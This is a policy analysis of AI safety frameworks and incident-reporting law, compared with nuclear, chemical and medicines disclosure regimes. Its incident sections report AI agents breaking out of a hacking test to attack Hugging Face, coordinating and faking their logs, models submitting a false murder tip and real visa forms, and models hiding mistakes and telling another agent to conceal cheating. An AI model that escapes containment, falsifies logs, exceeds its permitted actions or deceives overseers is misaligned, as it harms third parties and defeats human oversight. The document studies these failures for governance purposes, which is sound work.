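For AI, the most detailed evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent. Those provisions were public, but most companies had not adopted them. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report without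 interference, though at least Anthropic has since given its reviewers more freedom.

Some commitments became weaker after publication. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. The company had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that xAI had removed the thresholds because both versions were public, but publication did not prevent the removal. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify in writing any material change to a framework already in force, such as dropping thresholds.

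These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a terse framework could score worse than a careless company with a long one. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether publishing a framework changed anyone's behaviour. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the study scored.

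SB 53 could make frameworks vaguer, because it penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development can hardly break that commitment, unlike one that promises to pause at a stated score. Stelling and colleagues rated such discretionary language lower and found it in most of the frameworks, including for decisions as important as a pause. Since the legislature set no minimum standards, a cautious lawyer would probably advise developers to use more discretionary language.

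Publication can have more effect if it is conditional. The US board that oversees company auditors inspects audit firms and keeps certain criticisms private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, so the firm has a reason to act before the deadline. An AI regulator could do the same with faults in a developer's monitoring, but it would need a much shorter deadline because the developer may well have replaced the model after 12 months.

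## Incident reports: what is told, to whom and how soon

A developer can finish a safety case before sharing it, because the model's release can wait too, but after an incident other people may need some of the facts before anyone understands the rest. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and logs into a hospital supplier's network. Within hours, the supplier needs to know which accounts the agent used and what it changed. It doesn't need to know why the agent did this, and the developer probably couldn't say yet. An official who wants to warn other companies needs to know the method of attack. The public should hear early that the attack happened, but can wait to learn the method until the supplier has fixed the vulnerability.

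Disclosure tiers for an incident differ in timing as well as content. The first notice will be short and may be partly wrong, but a developer that waits until it is sure of every detail will warn people too late.

Candour also creates legal risk. A good report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this information helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The developer's lawyers may want the first notice to contain as little as possible, even though the supplier needs a lot of information at that point.

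NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A warning to the supplier fits neither definition, and AI laws mostly leave it out.

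### What the laws require

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

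The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the report to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every frontier developer has this duty, but only large ones face a penalty for ignoring it.

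From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to report an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, both states use essentially California's definition of an incident, which no AI breakout so far has clearly met. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* describes a broader, earlier version of New York's bill, which covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that version, a model that escaped or acted on its own could have qualified before anyone was hurt.

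The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act says only that reports must be made "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

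| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | Under the Code: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
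| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | The state | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Code's timetable suits incidents better than a single deadline does, because a signatory can send an incomplete account early and correct it later. After the first report, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code allows less time to report a cyberattack than a death, presumably because an attack can spread while the signatory is still writing the report.

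None of the deadlines in the table applies to warning the organisation the agent attacked. Data breach laws may require such a warning, but generally only if someone's personal data was exposed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company's first statement, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test.

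Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that on July 9 an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. Agents then entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for data that would help with the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

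Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI, which had developed the models responsible. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own models and announced this on July 21. It called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them early to help other defenders, which is a sensible use of an incomplete report. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, a period outside the scope of METR's August investigation.

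The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Hugging Face had presumably published its own account by then, so the official must have meant that OpenAI informed the Commission before making its own announcement, which gave the Commission at most five days' notice.

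California received no mandatory report. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, so the parts of the definition about stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The damage to Hugging Face was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.

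Only the part about deception is open to argument. Agents that fake their logs are arguably deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. But someone would still have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer decides it did not, it has no report to file and the office has nothing to review. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable general rule, but it is harder to defend when an AI system breaks out of its developer's control and attacks another company.

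Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" in descriptions of the attack. In her view, they confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that had been given the task and the access to carry it out. Her objection matters for reporting because a legal duty that depends on "loss of control" requires the developer to settle the cause before it knows whether it must report. A duty that depended on the effect, such as unauthorised entry into someone else's system, would avoid this problem.

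### The AI Office's response

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, and the Code, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report them. But the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary.

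The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, believe this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman disagreed, saying the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

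Under the official's reading, a developer might have no duties under the Act until its containment fails, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent failures. The Commission may have an easier argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model had already been released. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of the other model, which was still unreleased.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, four weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that in one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx's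 summary of that story says the Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and wanted more.

The October questions covered nearly the same subjects as those of August, so the two accounts may describe the same letters. But Punto Informatico links the October questions to advice from the Commission's panel of scientists, which met on October 9. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act, and nobody outside had said whether the letters were binding demands.

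Even this limited response shows an advantage over California's system, because the AI Office can ask follow-up questions after a thin report and penalise a misleading answer. The Office has about 125 staff for all its duties under the Act, which Benifei considers far too few.

### Detecting, warning and publishing

In October 2026, Philadelphia's police department complained about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" an incident. The complaint combines two delays with different causes. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the case. The case's dates are unusually clear.

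On July 18 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on the Philadelphia police department's site on unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective.

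According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on September 28. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published its report on October 9.

A deadline that starts on discovery would have affected only the nine days after discovery. Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit and missed a 72-hour one. (Neither applied, since a false tip in a spam folder is far from a critical safety incident.) The 72 days before discovery reflect poor monitoring, which such a deadline would not improve. It may even discourage companies from looking for incidents, because it applies only to those they find.

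OpenAI took longer to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, emailing about a month after discovering it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, puts the interval between the breach and the notice at 84 days, so OpenAI must have taken roughly 54 days to notice the breach. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. OpenAI sent the email to a general public inbox, so the warning might have taken still longer to reach anyone who could act on it. Agencies and large companies could reduce this risk by publishing a contact for AI incidents, as many already do for software flaws.

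Anthropic's visa application incident raises the question of what a public report should contain. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* counts one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. If Anthropic had noticed the May application at the time, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

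Anthropic told the government about the forms and published a report on several incidents without naming the systems. A State Department official supplied the details. Leaving out names is a reasonable default, because an affected organisation may need time to fix a weakness and may not want attention. But that organisation should be free to identify itself, and the developer should not ask it to keep quiet.

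Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has proposed changing the state's law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would directly address the detection delay, and it would plainly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would not cover the false tip or the visa forms, because the models in those cases didn't bypass security or take confidential information.

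### Voluntary reporting

Nearly everything the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports, victims or the press. OpenAI's reporting framework of September 2026 is meant to cover unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security incident. The company had put the German wiki case in that category.

The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes the first six reports in this category, in which models hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and used websites to pass information to each other. In one case, an unreleased model in training told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. No state law would have required any of these reports. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so the public waited about 11 months to learn of it. OpenAI said the six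 were not a complete account of the cases it knew about, so readers cannot tell which kinds of misbehaviour it left out.

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target.

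This definition works much better than California's for the events of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies, since the definition does not require a death. The visa forms probably qualify too. The false tip is less certain. Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms, but the definition includes "implicit" policies, and few operators would want their model to invent evidence in a murder case. An action that an outsider causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, does not count as uninstructed. The Mitiga executive's firm sells security services, but he makes a fair point in calling this a blind spot, because the affected organisation suffers the same damage either way.

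The last three practices deal with reporting, and they take the recipients in a sensible order:

1. The operator notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. It also shares timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident there.
2. It meets its legal duties to report to the government. It then voluntarily tells NIST's AI centre and the NSA's about control incidents and near misses, explaining what the agent did and why.
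3. It tells the public where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the timing as "as early as feasible".

Under the practices, operators should also preserve model weights, tamper-resistant logs and records of the agent's reasoning, as far as an investigation needs them. An investigator can then test the developer's account later, and errors in an early report are easier to correct.

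The White House wants reporting to be mandatory. On October 4, President Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. By October 9 the task force was calling incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, though UA.News notes that the report of this statement specified no enforcement mechanism or sanctions. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* that the group was considering mandatory reporting. Until Congress passes a law or an agency finds an existing one it can use, developers that ignore the task force risk political displeasure but not fines.

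NIST is working more slowly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency plans to revise its general incident-response guidance, possibly with a separate part for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The agency will also examine what information AI incident reports should share.

### What protects a candid report

A developer that follows the federal practices gives sensitive documents to agencies that are subject to public records requests. Its main protection against disclosure is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so it should get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything. The NSA can also rely on a 1959 law that shields information about its activities, so the NSA's copy of a report may be better protected than NIST's.

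SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. If a developer voluntarily told the state about something less serious, such as the visa forms, its letter might not qualify, and the developer would then have to rely on the law's general exemptions. A company that reports more than it must could therefore have less protection than one that reports only what is required.

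A report that is exempt from public records requests can still be obtained through a lawsuit. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a court can order a company to hand them over.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further for technical details of cyber threats. It protects companies from being sued for sharing these details under its rules, exempts what they share with the government from records requests, and preserves any legal privilege. It also limits regulators' use of the information against the company. The act would probably cover the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited to reach the internet, but it would not cover a form submitted to the wrong website. It also does not protect a company from being sued over the attack itself.

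Congress let the act lapse on September 30, 2025, revived it in November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Its protection after that date depends on another extension, so a developer's lawyers should confirm that the act is still in force before the company shares anything.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so it may help companies less than they expect. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had received the report, but the bank had also shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court found that the bank would have needed a very similar report anyway for business reasons. An AI developer that writes an after-action report because federal guidance recommends one could face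 the same argument.

Sending a privileged analysis to the government can also mean losing the privilege. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party that voluntarily gives the government privileged documents generally cannot withhold them from other opponents. The October practices do not address privilege, according to National Law Review, yet they particularly encourage developers to explain why an agent acted as it did. A cautious company would send the logs and the timeline and leave out its lawyers' analysis of what went wrong.

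Developers now have a concrete reason for such caution. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. He alleges that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the suit accuses it of misleading consumers and the public. OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that its effort to understand the problem has been extensive and transparent. A nonprofit had already filed a separate suit, which OpenAI calls meritless.

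The allegations are unproven, and California would have known about the attack through Hugging Face even if OpenAI had published nothing. But without OpenAI's admission, it would have been much harder to identify whose agents were responsible. The state is suing over an incident that its own officials had found too minor for a mandatory report, so a developer cannot assume that staying below the reporting threshold protects it from a lawsuit.

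### California's annual report

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The first edition may have almost nothing in it. If no incident met the definition in 2026, the correct total is zero. Yet the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October and thinks the real number is over 80. Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. A reader who saw only the official figure would be misled about the year. The office could prevent this by explaining the definition beside the total and giving the number of other reports it received, if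 the law allows it to count them.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve if there are incidents to report. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a journalist could identify the company by comparing an entry such as "one loss-of-control incident, involving internal use" with other coverage. The office could combine several years or use broader categories, but researchers would then learn less about what went wrong.

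California might also stop receiving some incident reports. SB 53 allows the office to recognise an equivalent federal standard, and a developer could then choose to comply with that standard instead, even if it does not require reports to California. The October practices would probably not qualify, because they are voluntary. If the office did recognise them, they would become binding on any developer that chose this route, because failing to follow them would violate state law. But California might learn about an incident only if the federal government passed the report on.

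### Near misses and safe harbours

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara at the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change alone would cover most of the events described here. The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

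The response to the attack on Hugging Face supports the case for sharing lessons. According to Hardwareluxx, the attack apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. At fewer than one run in 46,000, a company could easily miss such cases unless it had learned what to look for from another company's report.

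Agents often try forbidden actions, and if every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a state office with a few employees would receive more reports than it could read. The federal definition narrows what counts by requiring a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Regulators could also ask for an individual report only when a single safeguard stood between the agent and the outside world, and accept monthly totals for the rest, which would at least show whether a problem was getting worse.

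Near misses are a harder problem because they are often embarrassing and nobody outside the company knows about them. A developer gains little by reporting one honestly if a court could later treat the report as evidence that the developer had been warned. GovAI therefore recommends pilot schemes that offer safe harbours for early, candid reports. Aviation has long used protected reports of this kind.

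The main dispute is over how much a safe harbour should cover. Protecting the developer from liability for the incident would reward companies for confessing to negligence, at victims' expense. If the safe harbour protected only the report, victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other evidence. Hugging Face could probably have done this with its own logs. The Philadelphia police had only a single form in a spam folder, and without Anthropic's account would have known nothing about the model behind it.

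A safe harbour could instead protect the developer's explanation of why an incident happened, while leaving the logs, dates and names of affected systems available to courts. Engineers elsewhere need the explanation most, and lawyers are most likely to remove it. The protection should end if the developer conceals something, reports late or fails to warn the people affected. Bonta's case against OpenAI would then have to rest on what the company did and what it told the public before the attack, rather than on what it admitted afterwards. A safe harbour this narrow would be consistent with Clayton's statement that companies are responsible if their products hack other people's systems.

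## Tiered safety files in nuclear power, chemicals and medicines

For decades, companies that build reactors, store chlorine or sell medicines have given regulators files that mix safety evidence with trade secrets and details useful to an attacker. In each field, the law determines who holds the complete file, what other people may see and who decides. Each system has also failed in a way that an AI regulator could repeat.

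### Nuclear power: a sworn reason for each cut

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the NRC receives the full application. It publishes its final records unless it has a compelling reason not to. The rule on exceptions, 10 CFR 2.390, appears in eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. A request to protect commercial information goes through five steps:

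1. When the company files the document, it marks every page that contains such information and states the basis for withholding it. The NRC may publish anything the company has not marked.
2. A manager whose job includes reviewing the information swears an affidavit that locates each passage and describes the specific harm from disclosure. If the information belongs to a supplier, the supplier has to swear.
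3. As far as possible, the company puts the confidential information in a separate document. In practice, applicants usually file a proprietary version and a non-proprietary one.
4. The NRC decides whether the information is confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept it secret, whether owners customarily do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already public.
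5. If the information is confidential, the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to understand the basis and effects of the decision. It can still choose to publish.

The reactor designer Westinghouse leaves empty brackets in the public versions of its documents, each with a small letter that refers to a reason in the affidavit. Readers can see where text is missing and what kind of secret the company claims. CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information* reproduces a similar rule for environmental reviews, which calls for a non-proprietary summary of what a company wants withheld.

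The fifth step resembles the public-interest exception that Hattingh proposed for AI. Under either rule, the developer of the hypothetical hacking model might have to disclose the size of its monitoring trial, even if it had always kept that number secret.

A company whose request fails gets written reasons and the date the document will become public, and it cannot take the document back. It also cannot withdraw a document that an official decision is partly based on. Otherwise, a company could obtain a licence and then withdraw the evidence for it.

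Members of the public can ask the NRC for withheld text under its *Freedom of Information Act Regulations* and can sue if it refuses. People with a direct stake, including opponents of the plant, have a better route as parties to a licensing hearing. The NRC can let the parties read confidential material under a protective order and can hold closed sessions to discuss it, so critics can test the evidence without making it public.

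There is little evidence on how well this works. NRC (2003) reported that people who commented on an earlier proposal thought the process worked "fairly well", but many of them probably represented the companies that use it. The rule does not require the NRC to publish how many requests it refuses.

The rule treats reports on a plant's physical protection as confidential commercial information, whether or not they would interest a competitor. Stricter rules restrict the most sensitive security plans and classified material to people with a need to know.

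The NRC's worst disclosure failure came from applying such secrecy too widely. In 2004 it began withholding nearly everything about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, and the NRC concluded that the leak could have started an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The public learned of it more than a year later, from a report to Congress. The NRC then reviewed the withheld documents and released many of them. The NRC may well have been right to protect details of the plant's guards, but its secrecy covered nearly everything about the plant, including the accident.

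### European chemical sites: the amended report

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The European Commission explains that sites fall into a lower or upper tier depending on how much of certain dangerous substances they may hold. The operator of an upper-tier site must write a safety report showing that it has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. The report is essentially a safety case, and a national authority holds the full text.

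The European Union's *Information to the public* (Article 14) requires member states to keep basic information about each site permanently available online. People likely to be affected by a major accident at an upper-tier site must regularly receive clear instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Anyone can request the safety report itself.

The authority can withhold parts of the report at the operator's request or on its own initiative. The European Union's Article 22, *Access to information and confidentiality*, takes the permitted grounds from a 2003 directive on environmental information. They include public security and commercial confidentiality, and the directive tells authorities to interpret them narrowly and weigh the public interest in each case. If parts are withheld, the operator supplies an amended report, which the authority must approve. Anyone refused the full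 report can ask the authority to reconsider and then go to court.

The amended report may be a non-technical summary, but it must at least describe the general hazards and the potential effects on people's health and the environment. This minimum keeps an operator from replacing the report with a statement that the site is safe. But it does not guarantee that readers can follow the argument, because a ten-page leaflet could qualify as well as a full report with three paragraphs missing.

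In September 2019 a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen, an upper-tier site, sent a black cloud over the city. Five days later, officials published a list of the chemicals that had burned. Some critics blamed the delay on a 2017 government instruction that restricted access to sensitive details about such sites. The delay may have had other causes, but the episode shows that an authority needs to decide before an accident which parts of a file it will release immediately afterwards.

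### American chemical sites: reading rooms

The United States originally planned to publish even the worst-case scenarios. A 1990 law required chemical sites to analyse hypothetical accidents, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recalls that Congress wanted the results to be available to the public. By the late 1990s, security officials feared that terrorists would search an online database for the sites where an attack would kill the most people. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) recounts that concerns about public information led to the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999, which limited access to the accident scenarios. ("RMP" stands for the risk management plan that each site files.)

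The resulting rules, in eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, create several disclosure tiers:

| Reader | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, online | Some technical inputs, such as wind speed and the safeguards considered; whether an address might be in a danger zone | None |
| Visitor to a federal reading room | Paper copies of the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, anywhere in the country | Government photo identification, a signature and a statement that the visitor has not exceeded the limit |
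| Local resident or worker in a federal reading room | The scenarios for all sites in the local emergency planning district, and for others that threaten it | Proof of home or workplace and a signature |
| Government official | Electronic copies | Official use only |
| Qualified researcher | The scenarios, including the names of the sites | Terms that the EPA sets in consultation with the Attorney General |

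Visitors may take notes but may not photocopy or remove anything, according to the EPA's instructions. Some rooms belong to the EPA and others to the Justice Department, according to the department's *Chemical Hazard Information*. Visitors who lie about the monthly limit may face criminal penalties, and officials or researchers who give the public the restricted material may face them too.

The law protects the collection more than the individual facts. A local official may tell anyone the results for a particular site, orally or in writing, as long as she doesn't use the format of the official plan or the EPA's database. Local emergency committees may let people read the plans for nearby sites without checking identification. But officials and researchers may not publish national or statewide rankings of sites based on the scenarios. Finding the deadliest plant requires comparing many files,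 while a single file is of fairly little use to an attacker who has already chosen that plant. There were about 15,000 sites when the trade magazine ISHN described the programme, so a visitor who read the files for ten sites a month would need 125 years to read them all.

Congress and the two agencies set these limits for every site at once. Operators do not have to justify keeping their own scenarios secret, and the rules include no procedure for a reader who thinks a particular scenario is harmless. That reader can only try to change the rule or challenge it in court.

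The restriction did not apply to the executive summaries of the plans, where companies described their worst-case scenarios. ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* reports an EPA proposal to remove those details. An AI developer could make the same mistake by redacting a weakness from its safety case but describing it in the introduction.

### Who used the reading rooms

Very few people visited the federal rooms, and the EPA overestimated the number for years. In its 2010 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, the EPA assumed that about 1,800 people a year would visit. By 2016 it had cut that estimate to 300. Its 2022 filing, under the same title, gave an actual count of 76 visits in 2016–2018, down from 227 in the previous reporting period. The agency found about 10 visits a year in 2019–2021, when the pandemic disrupted access. The EPA's *Distribution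 of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* lists 36 visits in total for 2022–2024. These later counts seem to cover only the EPA's own rooms. None of the state and local agencies the EPA asked had recorded a visit.

The EPA attributes the decline to an independent website that publishes data from the plans. Inconvenience may also contribute, since most rooms require an appointment and nobody can take a copy home. But the online tool that checks whether an address might be in a danger zone has neither drawback, and it received only 349 inquiries in 2019. Many people who live near a plant probably don't know that either service exists.

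In the 2019 financial year, 14 visits to the headquarters room in Washington produced requests for 131 sites. That is an average of more than nine per visit out of a possible ten, so the monthly limit probably restricted some visitors. Each visit may have informed many other people if the visitors included a journalist or a lawyer for a local community, but the counts do not record who came or what they did with their notes. Given these counts, an AI regulator could not treat a reading room as evidence that the public had examined a safety case.

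The rooms cost little to run. From 2025, the EPA budgets about $1,400 a year in staff time for serving visitors and $3,300 for training the staff of all 55 rooms.

Access to less sensitive information is still disputed. The EPA introduced an online tool with basic facts about the sites in March 2024 and took it down the following spring. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argued that online access saves lives. In February 2026, EPA (2026) proposed changes to the whole programme. National Law Review reports that the changes would end companies' duty to give people hazard information on request. Instead, the EPA would list in its regulations what it shares through the tool.

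EDGI (2026), a group that monitors changes to federal environmental data, objected that the EPA had not supported its claim that security required limiting information. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued that too much transparency can undermine national security. The NRC's rule at least requires a company to identify each passage and describe the harm, whereas the chemical dispute concerns whole categories of information. In January, Mondaq reported that the EPA expected to issue a final rule in late 2026.

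People with access to a file also cannot learn from it about a danger it does not cover. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its plan under the risk management programme dealt with ammonia gas, but the explosion involved ammonium nitrate, which the programme did not regulate.

### Medicines: the company proposes and the agency decides

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually applies to the European Medicines Agency, which assesses the evidence before the European Commission grants or refuses permission. The agency holds the complete application, including reports on the clinical trials. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it publishes these reports after the decision, without waiting for a request.

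The company submits a copy with its proposed redactions marked. For each passage it considers commercially confidential, it must explain why the information is not already public and how disclosure would harm its legitimate economic interests. A general statement that competitors would benefit is not enough. The agency can accept the redaction, reject it or ask for a better explanation. If they still disagree, the agency decides, and the company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and block publication in the meantime. The company must also anonymise patient information.

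The agency's report on the first year, from October 2016, covers about 3,000 documents on 50 medicines. It accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies had proposed on commercial grounds. Of the 1.3 million pages that it published, 0.01 per cent contained such a redaction, or roughly 130 pages. (Redactions to protect patients come on top of this and can remove information that researchers need.)

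The companies knew the agency would check their claims, and most of the claims still failed. Some may have been honest mistakes about what was already public. But the result is a strong reason to doubt that all of developers' redactions would be justified under SB 53, where nobody reviews them before publication.

Policy 0070 also has tiers for readers. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. Those who give more identifying details and agree to use the reports only for non-commercial research can download them. The website had more than 3,600 users in its first year, far more than the chemical reading rooms ever recorded. However, doctors and researchers may have more use for trial reports than residents have for accident scenarios.

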